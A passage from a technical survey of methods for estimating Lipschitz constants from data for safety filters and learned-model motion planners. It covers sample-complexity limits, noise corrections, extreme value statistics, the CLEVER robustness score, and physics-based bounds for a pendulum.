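The proof relies on a bump that the samples miss. It packs the cube with non-overlapping balls, each just large enough to hold a smooth bump whose steepest slope is 2ε. The curvature limit makes their radius proportional to ε/K, so the number that fit is proportional to (MK/ε)ᵈ. If there are fewer samples than balls, at least one ball contains no sample. The data are then the same for a flat function, whose constant is 0, and for a function with a bump in that ball, whose constant is 2ε. Any estimate based on these data is therefore off by at least ε for one of the two functions.

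Huang and colleagues also present an algorithm that matches this rate, called LCLS (Lipschitz Constant Estimation by Least Squares Regression). It divides the domain into small cells, fits a linear function to the samples in each cell, and returns the largest gradient. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of samples, whereas comparing all pairs takes quadratic time.

For the largest observed slope itself, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove a result for n uniform random samples of a twice continuously differentiable function. The paper uses archived data to design a first controller that is safe enough for a learning algorithm to start from. For small δ, the largest slope is at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ with a probability of at least

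1 − 3 exp(−n κ δ²ᵈ⁻¹).

The proof requires one sample in each of two narrow cones that start at the function's steepest point and open in opposite directions along the gradient. The slope between these two samples is close to L. Both the length and the relative width of the cones shrink with δ, so their volume shrinks as δ²ᵈ⁻¹ and the number of samples needed grows accordingly.

The theorem limits how far the estimate is likely to fall short, but a user can't calculate this limit without knowing κ and C₀. κ depends on the dimension, and C₀ depends on the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, near the steepest point. The theorem also assumes that the region spanned by the samples contains the steepest part of the function. For 1.5 sin(q), for instance, Chakrabarty and colleagues require this region to include zero, where the slope is 1.5.

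Noise increases the number of samples needed. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and randomly placed samples, Huang shows that this number must grow at least as fast as σ²MᵈKᵈ⁺² log(MK/ε)/εᵈ⁺⁴, and that LCLS achieves this rate. The result is asymptotic and concerns the closely related task of finding a point where the function is almost as steep as its Lipschitz constant allows. The same rate is known for estimating the function's partial derivatives everywhere, so estimating only the constant does not improve the asymptotic rate. If the noise is only known to be uncorrelated, with zero mean and finite variance, the guarantee for LCLS requires even more samples.

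The table compares these rates in six dimensions. The first and third are the best possible, while the other two are sample counts that have been proven sufficient.

| Setting | Number of samples grows as | Extra data to halve the error, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, best method | 1/εᵈ | 64 times |
| No noise, largest slope from random samples | 1/δ²ᵈ⁻¹ | 2,048 times |
| Gaussian noise, best method | log(1/ε)/εᵈ⁺⁴ | slightly more than 1,024 times |
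| Any uncorrelated noise with finite variance, LCLS | 1/ε²ᵈ⁺⁴ | 65,536 times |

With a known K, these results also give an upper bound on L. Huang adds the worst-case error to the LCLS estimate, which without noise means adding a constant times MK/n^(1/d). K doesn't have to be tight, but a larger K makes the added term larger. With noise, the bound holds only with a chosen probability, and the added term shrinks very slowly. The thesis calls these terms too conservative for predicting a system's behaviour from noisy data, which is its application, and uses the plain LCLS estimate there instead. That estimate may be too low, and the thesis reports that it can be far too low when the curvature is large relative to the amount of data.

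### Noise can push the estimate either way

The largest observed slope cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant when measurements are exact, but it can when they are noisy. If each output may be off by up to 0.01, noise can change the difference between two outputs by up to 0.02. This changes the observed slope by at most 0.2 for samples 0.1 apart, but by as much as 200 for samples 0.0001 apart. Among 100 random points on an interval of length 1, the closest two are typically about that near. Adding samples brings the closest pairs nearer together, so the uncorrected estimate tends to grow without limit.

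An estimate that is too high because of noise is still not a safe choice. Its size depends on which samples happened to be close together, so it does not account for steep regions the samples missed. It may also be so large that the filter rejects almost every command.

A correction is available if the noise has known bounds. Suppose that each recorded output is within v of its true value and each recorded input is within s. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, subtract 2v from the output difference and add 2s to the input distance:

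corrected slope = (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2v) / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2s),

where y and z are the recorded values and y is a single component of the output. The estimate is the largest corrected slope, or zero if all of them are negative.

To see that this restores a lower bound, start with the true values. The true outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the true inputs. That distance is at most ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2s, because each input may have moved by s. The recorded outputs can differ by 2v more than the true ones. Together,

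|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L · (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2s) + 2v.

Subtracting 2v and dividing by the bracket shows that every corrected slope is at most L. For example, if two recorded inputs are 0.1 apart and their outputs differ by 0.30, the raw slope is 3. With bounds v = 0.01 and s = 0.005, the corrected slope is 0.28/0.11, or about 2.5. The data prove that L is at least 2.5, but not that it is at least 3.

The bound v must include every disturbance that affects the recorded output. Jin and colleagues' model includes both sensor noise and process noise, which disturbs the system's actual next state. Their printed formula subtracts twice the sensor noise but omits the process noise. To guarantee a lower bound in their setting, v must be the sum of both noise limits, as it is in the paper's main theorem.

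The correction is sensitive to the choice of v. Huang notes that, without input noise, the estimate grows towards infinity as data accumulate if the bound is understated, and settles below the true constant if it is overstated. In the tent example, if the stated bound exceeds the true one by 0.0125, the correction removes at least 0.025 more than the noise can add. That is the full height of the bump, so the estimate cannot rise above 0.5 however many samples are taken.

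LCLS avoids this choice because it averages out the noise within each cell. In Huang's tests with bounded noise, the corrected largest slope needed fewer samples than LCLS when its noise bound was exactly right, but showed no sign of converging when the bound was 20% too high. On a test function with three inputs and a constant of about 30.5, LCLS brought the error below 0.5 in 8.5 seconds, while the corrected slope with the right noise bound took about 4,000 seconds. Because LCLS averages, its estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on L.

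For normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound on L. The method takes several measurements at each sampled input and averages them. It then finds the smallest constant for which some function with that constant passes within a set cutoff of these averages. The true function meets this cutoff with probability 1 − α, so the smallest constant is at most L with at least that probability. The paper proves that this bound approaches L as the number of sampled inputs grows.

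Keslin suggests that a large α makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant L, so that it could serve as an upper bound "in some sense". This is too weak for a safety proof, because the theorem guarantees only a maximum for how often the estimate exceeds L. With α = 0.9, that maximum is 90%, but the real frequency can be close to zero if the samples miss a steep region.

### A high-probability claim that leaves the constant open

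Jin and colleagues also claim that, with enough data, their estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. Their method uses the estimate to check whether a new trajectory could have come from a system with unknown dynamics, given only earlier noisy samples from that system. If the estimate is too low, the method may reject a trajectory that the system produced.

The guarantee for this estimate relies on a standard result from learning theory. Suppose a line is chosen to lie on the correct side of N independent examples. If N is at least (1/ε) · ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the line is wrong for at most a fraction ε of new examples. Here, each example is a pair of samples, and the line is wrong if the slope between them exceeds the estimated constant.

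This limits how often pairs violate the estimate, but not by how much. In the tent example, only about 2% of random pairs include a point in the bump, so at most that share has a slope above 0.5. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the result requires 150 examples, and the estimate of 0.5 satisfies it even though it is 11 times too small. A safety filter can't ignore the pairs that violate the estimate, since a planner may repeatedly steer the system into that region. The result also requires independent examples, but pairs built from one data set share samples, and pairs from the same trajectory are also related in time.

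### Data recorded along trajectories

Robot data usually come from continuous runs rather than independently chosen states, so each measured state is the output of one step and the input of the next. The same sensor noise therefore affects both, which is why the correction needs the input term s. If the input combines several past measurements, as in Jin and colleagues' work, s has to combine their noise limits. For three readings that may each be off by up to 0.01, s is about 0.017 in Euclidean distance.

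Successive samples from a trajectory are also close together and may leave large regions of the domain unvisited, so 10,000 of them can cover much less of it than 10,000 random points. The sample-size results above assume either random samples over the whole domain or a design that covers every cell, so they don't apply to trajectory data without further work.

Feedback can make the estimate too low even along the paths the robot visits. In the earlier example, the next state is 1.2x + u and the feedback is u = −0.4x. When two recorded states differ by 1, the commands differ by 0.4 and the next states by 0.8. The Euclidean distance between the two inputs (x, u) is about 1.077, so every observed slope is about 0.74. The true constant with respect to state and command together is √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.56. More data under the same feedback never changes the estimate, because the command always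 changes in fixed proportion to the state. Varying the command independently of the state, for example by adding small random changes to it, makes steeper slopes observable.

### Updating the estimate online

A system can keep raising its estimate as it collects more data. Calliess and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this approach, LACKI ("lazily adapted constant kinky inference"), in 2020. Kinky inference predicts a function's values from its samples and a Lipschitz constant. It intersects the intervals that the samples allow for a new output, as the game-abstraction method in the first section does, and then predicts the midpoint of their intersection.

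If L is smaller than the slope between two samples, the intervals they imply do not overlap at points between them. LACKI prevents this by raising L just enough to fit the data, after allowing for a stated noise bound. When a new sample arrives, the algorithm only computes the slopes between it and the stored samples. With 10,000 stored samples, that is 10,000 slopes instead of about 50 million for all pairs. If a new slope exceeds the current constant, earlier margins may have been too small.

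The rule keeps the constant consistent with every sample seen so far, but the next sample may violate it, and the rule corrects the constant only after the system has entered the steeper region. Huang reports that the original LACKI work proves worst-case bounds on the prediction error that hold even when the estimated constant is below the true one. Such a bound must depend on something that can't be determined from the data, since a function with a bump between the samples produces the same samples and the same prediction as one without it. The bound can help to analyse how the method behaves, but it can't supply an error margin from data alone.

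### Differentiating a model at the current state

Some safety filters recompute a local constant as the system runs. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (December 2025) uses locally estimated constants to interpolate between control actions already certified as safe. The paper claims that this keeps the system within its constraints for states near those seen in training, and tests the method on an aircraft wing that bends in turbulence.

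The derivative of a model at the current state, or a finite difference between two nearby model outputs, is the local estimate that takes the least computation. It avoids applying the steepest slope in the whole domain everywhere. But the derivative describes the model only arbitrarily close to one state, while the filter needs a constant that holds between all the states whose outputs the proof compares. For example, gravity's torque on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of the pendulum's angle from the vertical. The slope of the torque with respect to angle is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, but 0.5 radians away the slope's magnitude is 48% of its maximum.

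A curvature bound closes this gap. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, the constant within a radius r of the current state is at most the slope at that state plus K · r. For the pendulum, with the effect scaled so that K = 1, this gives 0.5 within 0.5 radians, slightly above the true 0.48. By itself, the slope at the current state is only a lower bound on the local constant.

Even with that term, the result applies only to the model being differentiated. If that is a learned model g, the result doesn't bound the slope of f or of f − g, and neither does any other certificate for g. Taking the steepest slope of a fitted model over the whole domain has the same weakness. Huang discusses optimisation methods that do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a function and its uncertainty. According to the thesis, the result can differ greatly from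 the true constant in the worst case, and it needs an added term that depends on K and the number of samples.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

The oldest way to correct an estimate that is too low is to multiply it by a factor r, as Roman Strongin did with the largest slope in a method published in 1973. Huang notes that most later estimators for functions of unknown form build on this idea. If r = 2, the estimate is high enough whenever the data contain a slope of at least L/2, which is much easier to find than a slope close to L.

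Choosing a large enough factor requires knowing the size of the shortfall, which can't be determined from the data. In the tent example, the factor would have to be 11 when all samples miss the bump. For the error of the model g(x) = 0.5x, no factor is large enough, because the largest observed slope is zero. In practice, a flexible model trained until it fits its data almost perfectly has errors close to zero at those points, so an engineer who estimates the constant from the training data may obtain the smallest margin for the model that has overfitted most. Errors on held-out data give a more reliable estimate, although the held-out samples can also miss a steep region.

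A factor r is justified if it comes from a curvature bound K. In one dimension, r · L̂ is at least L̂ + K · h/2 if r is at least 1 + K · h/(2L̂). With L̂ = 0.5, K = 10 and h = 0.01, a factor of 1.1 is enough. A factor of 2 chosen by habit might also be enough, but confirming that requires a similar calculation.

### Smoothing the distribution of slopes

Chakrabarty and colleagues reject Strongin's factor as "provably unreliable", citing an earlier theorem, and instead use the data to set how far the estimate goes beyond the largest slope. They treat the observed slopes as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is L. They estimate this distribution with kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed slope with a small smooth curve and averages the curves. Their estimate of L is the largest value at which the resulting density is still above a small threshold β. Because the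 smoothing spreads each slope out, the density normally extends beyond the largest observed slope, and a lower β gives a higher estimate.

The tests covered five functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples, two values of β and 100 runs for each setting. Every estimate was above the true constant. With 100 samples, the average excess was between 2% and 15%, depending on the function and β. For sin(x) + sin(2x/3), whose constant is 1.667 on the interval tested, the average estimate fell from 1.780 with 100 samples to 1.684 with 500 at the larger β.

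These results are encouraging for smooth functions that the samples cover well. But a hundred points cover an interval far more densely than a six-dimensional domain, and none of the five functions has a steep region as small as the tent. If all samples miss the tent, every slope is 0.5, and the estimated density is a narrow peak at 0.5 whose upper end gives no indication of the true constant, 5.5. A related method, which fits a Weibull distribution to the largest slopes, starts from the same data.

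The paper's stability guarantee also needs more than the sampling theorem proves. The controller is proven to stabilise the system if the estimate is at least L, and the paper says this holds with the same probability as the estimation result. But the theorem shows only that the largest sampled slope is probably not far below L, so the paper relies on its experiments for the claim that the smoothed estimate is above L.

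## Correcting the estimate with extreme value statistics

The largest observed slope falls short of the Lipschitz constant by an unknown amount. In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang proposed estimating this shortfall with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Their method draws many batches of samples, records the steepest slope in each batch, and uses the spread of these maxima to infer the upper end of the distribution of slopes, which is the Lipschitz constant.

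### How batch maxima point to the constant

Draw two random points from the domain and compute the slope between them. Suppose that, for small t, the slope exceeds L − t with probability c · t^β, where c and β depend on the function. The largest of N independent slopes stays below L − t only if all of them do, which has probability

(1 − c · t^β)^N ≈ exp(−N · c · t^β).

Writing w for L − t turns this into the distribution function of the reverse Weibull distribution:

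F(w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and F(w) = 1 for w ≥ γ.

Here γ is the upper endpoint, which equals L. The scale α measures how far the maxima typically fall below γ, and it shrinks as the batches grow. The shape β depends on how rare slopes near L are.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem gives this argument a more general basis. If the suitably rescaled maxima of ever larger batches converge to a limiting distribution, it must be a reverse Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet distribution. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint, so the method works only if the maxima follow it.

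Knuth and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm:

1. Draw N independent pairs of points, compute the slope of each pair and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate of γ and its standard error.
4. Compare the fit with the maxima in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions. Stop if the test rejects the fit at the 5% level.
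5. Add a multiple of the standard error to the estimate of γ. For a confidence of ρ = 0.975, the multiple is 1.96.

The result is meant to exceed the true constant with probability ρ. A higher ρ gives a larger constant and therefore a more cautious filter.

### A planner built on three estimated constants

Knuth and colleagues use these estimates in a motion planner that uses the learned model g to search for a path and keeps only steps that the real robot can follow. They give the model the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, so the command u enters linearly.

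At each step, a feedback law uses the robot's actual state to compute the command that should, according to g, lead to the next planned state. Since f and g differ by at most the margin ε, the robot arrives within ε of that state. Correcting from the actual state each time keeps errors from compounding over the horizon. The planner must verify in advance that a suitable command will exist. This check requires the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, which limit how much the model can change within a distance ε of the plan. The system must also have at least as many control inputs as states.

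The guarantee therefore depends on three constants, those of f − g, g₀ and g₁. If each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975 and uses independent samples, all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. Without independence, the probability is still at least 1 − 3 × 0.025 = 0.925. It applies to a run of any length because it concerns the constants, not a particular path.

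The planner also requires the constant of f − g to be below 1. It must keep a ball of radius ε around each planned point inside the trusted domain, which extends a distance r from the training points. A single training point can vouch for the whole ball if r is larger than ε. The covering distance is at most r, so ε is at most the largest training error plus L · r. It follows that r is large enough if

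r > (largest training error)/(1 − L).

With a training error of 0.1, r must exceed 0.125 if L = 0.2 and 1.0 if L = 0.9. If L = 1, no radius satisfies the condition, and the algorithm reports failure.

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner on a two-dimensional system with sinusoidal dynamics, a simulated quadrotor with six states and six inputs, and a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints. The baseline was a similar tree search without the trusted domain or the feedback check. The table gives the worst distance between plan and execution under feedback.

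| System | Samples for the estimate | Fitted end point + allowance | Margin ε | Worst error, planner | Worst error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 1,000 | 0.117 + 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 + 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.011 or 0.008 | 153.26 |
| Kuka arm, free space | 275 | 0.087 + 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |
| Kuka arm, with a table | 1,696 | 0.156 + 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 | collided |

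The worst quadrotor error is 0.011 in the paper's text but 0.008 in its results table, both well within the margin. The quadrotor also avoided obstacles in all 500 runs with different random seeds, and the arm avoided the table in all 20. The arm's collision check only sampled joint positions near the plan, so the paper does not claim that the check would catch every collision.

For the two-dimensional system and the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues gave the baseline an advantage by also running it with a model trained on more data and reporting the smaller of its two errors. It still failed because it planned through regions where the model was wrong. The new planner's results also depended on its feedback law. When the two-dimensional system followed the planner's commands without feedback, the largest error per run averaged 12.84, worse than the baseline's 10.39.

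### Systems with fewer inputs than states

Many robots have fewer inputs than states. A car, for example, can't move sideways. Chou and colleagues extend the planner to such systems with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which feedback pulls neighbouring trajectories together at some rate λ. Model error pushes them apart, and it grows as the robot strays from the plan and from the data. The net rate at which the error bound shrinks is

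λ − L · √(m₁/m₀),

where L is the constant of the model error and m₁ and m₀ are the metric's largest and smallest eigenvalues over the trusted domain.

For a simulated rope with 22 states, the paper reports λ = 0.0625, L = 0.023, m₁ = 3.36 and m₀ = 1, which gives a rate of about 0.020. If the true L were 0.035, the rate would be negative and the bound would grow along the path. An estimate of L that is a third too low can therefore make a growing error bound appear to shrink. For some controllers, L is also multiplied by a factor for the strength of the feedback. With this factor, the constants reported for a six-state quadrotor give a rate of about −0.06, so its bound already grows with time and limits the length of a plan.

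The method estimates up to five quantities in this way, each with ρ = 0.975, which gives a combined probability of about 0.88. Only the constant of the model error needs new data from the real system. The others are properties of the learned networks, which a computer can evaluate as often as needed, so their batches can be much larger.

Chou and colleagues compared the planner with four simpler ones. The table shows how often the real trajectory left its predicted error bound.

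| Error bound used by the planner | Car, 50 trials | Quadrotor, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, inside the trusted domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside the domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the domain | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Lipschitz bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

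The first and last rows use the same estimated constant. It worked in the region its samples came from but failed almost everywhere else.

### Noisy systems

Both planners assume noiseless training data, because with noise the observed slopes have no upper limit. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, tried the slope method on a simulated ten-state quadrotor with added noise, a real CrazyFlie quadrotor and a real Jackal ground robot. They fitted a general distribution that covers all three limiting families. Its shape parameter is negative for the reverse Weibull and positive for the Fréchet, which has no upper end. The fitted values were 0.62, 0.33 and 0.16, so in all three cases the method returned an infinite constant and the planner could not find a path, which is a safe failure because the user can see it.

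The 2022 paper instead trains a second network, w, to predict the largest error at each state and command. The method then collects fresh samples, computes how far the actual error exceeds w at each one, and applies extreme value statistics to the batch maxima of this excess. It adds the estimated maximum, φ, to w everywhere. Because each excess is computed from a single sample, the method never divides by a small distance, and φ stays finite as long as the noise is bounded.

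If each of five estimated constants holds with a confidence of 0.99, the probability that all five hold is about 0.95. The real trajectories stayed within their bounds in every run. The Jackal completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision, while a planner that ignored the error bound collided in 40% of its runs. The Jackal's planner found no paths across a patch of rough ground, where w was large.

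This approach bounds the model error directly, without the Lipschitz constant of f − g, but it can fail in the same way. If the samples miss a small region with a large error, neither w nor φ accounts for that error.

### What the stated confidence leaves out

Knuth and colleagues point out that the probability ρ is valid only as the batch size N approaches infinity. For finite batches, the real probability can be far lower. In the six-dimensional example from the previous section, 100,000 uniform samples all miss the bump about 90% of the time. Suppose the bump has slopes of 5 and the rest of the function is smooth with a constant of 0.5. If the samples miss the bump, the batch maxima are the same as they would be without it, so the fit can look excellent and the upper confidence limit will be close to 0.5. The method therefore gives 97.5% confidence in a constant that is too low, and this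 happens in about nine data sets out of ten.

The theorem still holds because larger batches eventually sample the bump. But the algorithm draws its pairs independently, and the chance that both points of a pair land in the bump is one in a trillion.

High dimensions can make the estimate unreliable even if the function has no hidden bump. If a smooth function has a single steepest point inside the domain, a slope comes within t of L only when both sampled points lie within a distance of order √t of the steepest point and the line between them is within an angle of order √t of the gradient. The probability of this is proportional to t^((3d−1)/2) in d dimensions, so β is 1 in one dimension and 8.5 in six. The end point of a reverse Weibull lies one standard deviation above the average batch maximum when β = 1, but about seven above it when β = 8.5, far outside the recorded maxima. A small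 error in the fitted shape can then move the estimated end point a long way.

In one dimension, the problem is instead that the allowance of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the estimate of γ is approximately normally distributed. R. L. Smith showed in 1985 that this standard result for maximum likelihood holds only if β is greater than 2.

The experiments also used little data for some of the estimates. For the arm in free space, 275 samples make at most 137 pairs that share no sample, and the algorithm must split these into batches. The function has 14 inputs, seven joint angles and seven commands, so 137 pairs are very far from the limit the theorem describes. Using each sample in several pairs would give more slopes, but the slopes would no longer be independent.

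There are other reasons to doubt that the samples were independent. The arm's data came from expert trajectories and random perturbations around them, whereas the algorithm requires uniform draws from the domain. The quadrotor's training inputs came from Halton sampling, a deterministic sequence that spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. If the held-out samples came from the same sequence, they weren't independent either. For the real CrazyFlie, the 2022 paper kept only some of the points along each trajectory to make them approximately independent.

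The way the planner chooses its trusted domain weakens the claim further. The algorithm estimates L, enlarges r if it is too small, and estimates L again from the same pool of samples. It stops when the estimate is small enough for planning. This favours estimates that happen to be low, but the probability ρ applies to a single estimate on a domain fixed in advance.

Passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does little to settle these doubts. Knuth and colleagues report p-values between 0.37 and 0.58, well above the threshold of 0.05, but a high p-value only means that the test detected no clear mismatch. With 50 batches, the fitted and observed distribution functions can differ by almost 0.19 before the test rejects the fit. The usual threshold is also too lenient when the same maxima are used to fit and test the distribution. Finally, the test is least sensitive near the ends of the distribution,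 and γ is the upper end.

The low tracking errors don't confirm the constant either. Under the feedback law, the tracking error after each step equals the model error at the state and command just used. The experiments therefore show only that the model error stayed below ε along the paths taken, which can happen even when L is much too low. The quadrotor's worst error was at least 12 times smaller than its margin, so the tests would not have revealed even a large error in L. The runs on each system also shared one estimate, so 500 safe runs give little evidence of how often a new data set would produce an estimate below the true constant.

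A direct test would take a system with a known Lipschitz constant, repeat the whole estimation on many new data sets, and count how often the estimate falls below that constant. The two-dimensional system and the quadrotor would suit this test because the equations of f are known and a computer can search for the steepest slope of f − g.

Correcting for finite batches would require knowing how quickly the distribution of maxima approaches its limit. That rate depends on how rare slopes close to L are, which can't be estimated from the samples if they have missed the steepest region. Any finite-sample guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about the function, such as the curvature bound K from the previous section.

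### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Machine learning researchers had already argued over the same statistics. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used them to measure how far an image must change before a classifier assigns it to a different class. Suppose the top class scores 2 points more than a rival, and the difference between their scores has a Lipschitz constant of 4 near the image. The two scores can't be equal until the image has moved by at least 2/4 = 0.5. The paper's score, called CLEVER, is the smallest such distance over all rivals, capped at the radius within which the constant applies. If the estimated constant were 2 instead of 4, the score would be 1.0 and the classifier would seem twice as robust as it is.

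Weng and colleagues found that Wood and Zhang's slopes perform poorly for deep networks, so they sample the norm of the gradient instead. The steepest region is then easier to find, because one sample point near it is enough. For the smooth function considered above, β drops from 8.5 to 3 in six dimensions. A robotics engineer can sample gradient norms for the learned model g, but usually not for f − g, because the real system provides only next states, not derivatives.

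Later in 2018, the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER can overstate robustness when a network's gradients are masked, and that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. Rounding the input is one way to mask gradients. If a network first rounds each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels, its output is piecewise constant. The gradient is zero at almost every point, so every sampled gradient norm is zero, and so is the estimated Lipschitz constant. But the output jumps where the rounding changes level, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

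A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), addresses gradient masking by combining the score with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which replaces a step such as rounding with a differentiable one when computing gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer image classifier and also derived a second version of the score for twice-differentiable classifiers.

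The follow-up answers only part of Goodfellow's objection. It helps if the evaluator knows which step hides the gradients and can find a good replacement. But the samples can still miss the steepest region, so the score is not a bound, and that part of the objection still applies to safety proofs.

More recently, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) improved the sampling and left out the extrapolation in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. Their method divides a network's input domain into regions and takes more samples where the gradients found so far are large or vary widely, or where there are few samples. It gave more accurate estimates than uniform sampling with the same number of samples. The paper states that the estimate is always a lower bound on the constant and that its bias disappears only in the limit. The method can therefore show that a claimed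 upper bound for g is too low, but it can't supply one.

### Guarantees on the share of violations

Another kind of guarantee holds for a finite number of samples. The estimate L̂ is the largest slope among N independently drawn pairs. If a share q of all pairs have slopes above s, L̂ can fall below s only if all N sampled slopes do, which has probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.001 and N = 4,603, this is 1%. So with 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of pairs drawn the same way have slopes above L̂.

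This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which chooses a value that satisfies a condition on every random sample and then bounds how often new samples will violate it. Results in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning have the same form, including the one that Jin and colleagues use for their estimate. The statement is exact for finite N and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does not limit how far the slopes of violating pairs can exceed L̂.

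Going from a small share q to the constant L again requires knowing the tail of the slope distribution. If slopes near L follow the power law with β = 8.5, cutting q by a factor of 1,000 reduces the distance to L by a factor of only about 2.3.

Random pairs also differ from the pairs a safety filter uses. The filter compares a new state with a nearby data point, but random pairs are rarely close together in high dimensions. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, only about five random pairs in a million are less than 0.1 apart. Even if all of these close pairs had slopes above L̂, a guarantee that allows one violation in 1,000 could still be true.

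An engineer can test the pairs that the filter uses by drawing new states and commands at random, measuring the next state for each, and checking whether the model error exceeds the margin computed from the existing data. If 4,603 independent tests show no violation, then with 99% confidence the margin fails for at most one state–command pair in 1,000 under the test distribution. This bound may not hold for the commands a planner chooses, because they don't come from that distribution.

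## Bounding the true system from physical knowledge

Mechanics can often supply the limit on slope that samples alone can't. If an engineer knows the equations of motion up to a few parameters, their derivative limits the slope of f at every state, including states that nobody has recorded. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the next state as a function of the current state, the command and the parameters, and differentiate it.
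2. Choose an interval for each unknown parameter that is certain to contain its true value.
3. Find the largest norm of the derivative over the operating region and over all parameter values in the intervals.

On a convex region, the result is a Lipschitz bound on f if the equations describe the system. The third step needs the true maximum, not the largest value on a grid. For a large system, an engineer can bound the magnitude of each entry of the derivative matrix separately, then take the spectral norm of the matrix of these bounds. This norm is never less than the true maximum.

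### A pendulum

Let θ be a pendulum's angle from the hanging position, ω its angular velocity and k gravity divided by length, which is 9.81 for a length of one metre. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the simplest equations for the next state are

θ⁺ = θ + 0.05 · ω
ω⁺ = ω − 0.05 · k · sin θ.

The derivative with respect to the state is a matrix with rows (1, 0.05) and (a, 1), where a = −0.05 · k · cos θ. Its spectral norm is

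(|a + 0.05| + √(4 + (a − 0.05)²)) / 2.

This is about 1.26 when the pendulum hangs down (a = −0.4905) and 1.29 when it stands upright (a = 0.4905). A norm is a convex function of the matrix entries, so its maximum over a range of a is at one end. The bound for all angles is therefore 1.29. If k can be as large as 12, a can reach 0.6 and the bound rises to about 1.36.

Data from small swings near the hanging position would miss the larger values. Without noise, no pair of such samples can have a slope above 1.26, however many samples are collected. The 3% shortfall compounds with each step. Over 20 steps, the one-step margin ε grows by a factor of about 370 with L = 1.26, 590 with L = 1.29 and 1,330 with L = 1.36.

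The shortfall is far larger for the model error f − g. Suppose the recorded swings stay within 0.3 radians of hanging straight down, and g is the linear model that replaces sin θ with θ. The slope of f − g is then 0.4905 · (1 − cos θ), which is at most 0.022 in the recorded region but 0.98 when the pendulum is upright, about 45 times as much.

The norm also depends on the choice of units. If the engineer divides angular velocity by √9.81 before measuring distances, the upright norm falls from 1.29 to 1.16 and the 20-step factor from 590 to about 110, with all errors measured in the new units. No further rescaling can lower the norm, because 1.16 is also the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which a small deviation in the worst direction grows at each step.

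### What the equations leave out

Even for an ideal pendulum, 1.29 isn't quite a bound on f. The equations hold the velocity and acceleration constant during each step, whereas a real pendulum's change continuously. To bound the exact motion, let p and q be the differences in angle and angular velocity between two trajectories. The rate of change of p is q, and that of q is c · p for some c between −k and k. The squared distance p² + q² therefore grows at a rate of 2(1 + c)pq, which is at most (1 + k)(p² + q²). Over 0.05 seconds, the distance grows by a factor of at most

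exp(0.05 · (1 + k)/2).

This is about 1.31 for k = 9.81 and 1.38 for k = 12, slightly above the values from the simple equations.

Real hardware adds effects that neither calculation includes. Viscous friction, which is proportional to speed, only adds another parameter with an interval. Dry friction changes direction when the pendulum does, so the next velocity in the one-step equations jumps at zero speed and there is no finite Lipschitz constant. A rubber end stop that adds 400 to the restoring term raises the constant from about 1.3 to about 17 while the arm presses against it, and a rigid stop leaves no finite constant.

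Delays and flexing parts can give two identical recorded states different next states, because the motor may be responding to the previous command or the arm may still be bending from an earlier movement. No function of the recorded state alone describes such a system. The engineer has to add the earlier commands or the bending to the state and derive the bound again.

A high-fidelity simulator can include many of these effects. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) name such simulations and physical knowledge as sources of Lipschitz constants, and leave practitioners to judge each case. In a simulator, engineers can start from dangerous states, repeat a step without noise and use an optimiser to search for the steepest slope. But the slope they find is still an estimate, and it describes the simulator's equations rather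 than the machine.

If a realistic simulator produces a slope above the analytic bound, the engineer's equations have probably left something out. A lower slope doesn't confirm the bound, since the simulator and the equations may omit the same effect.

### Narrowing the parameters with data

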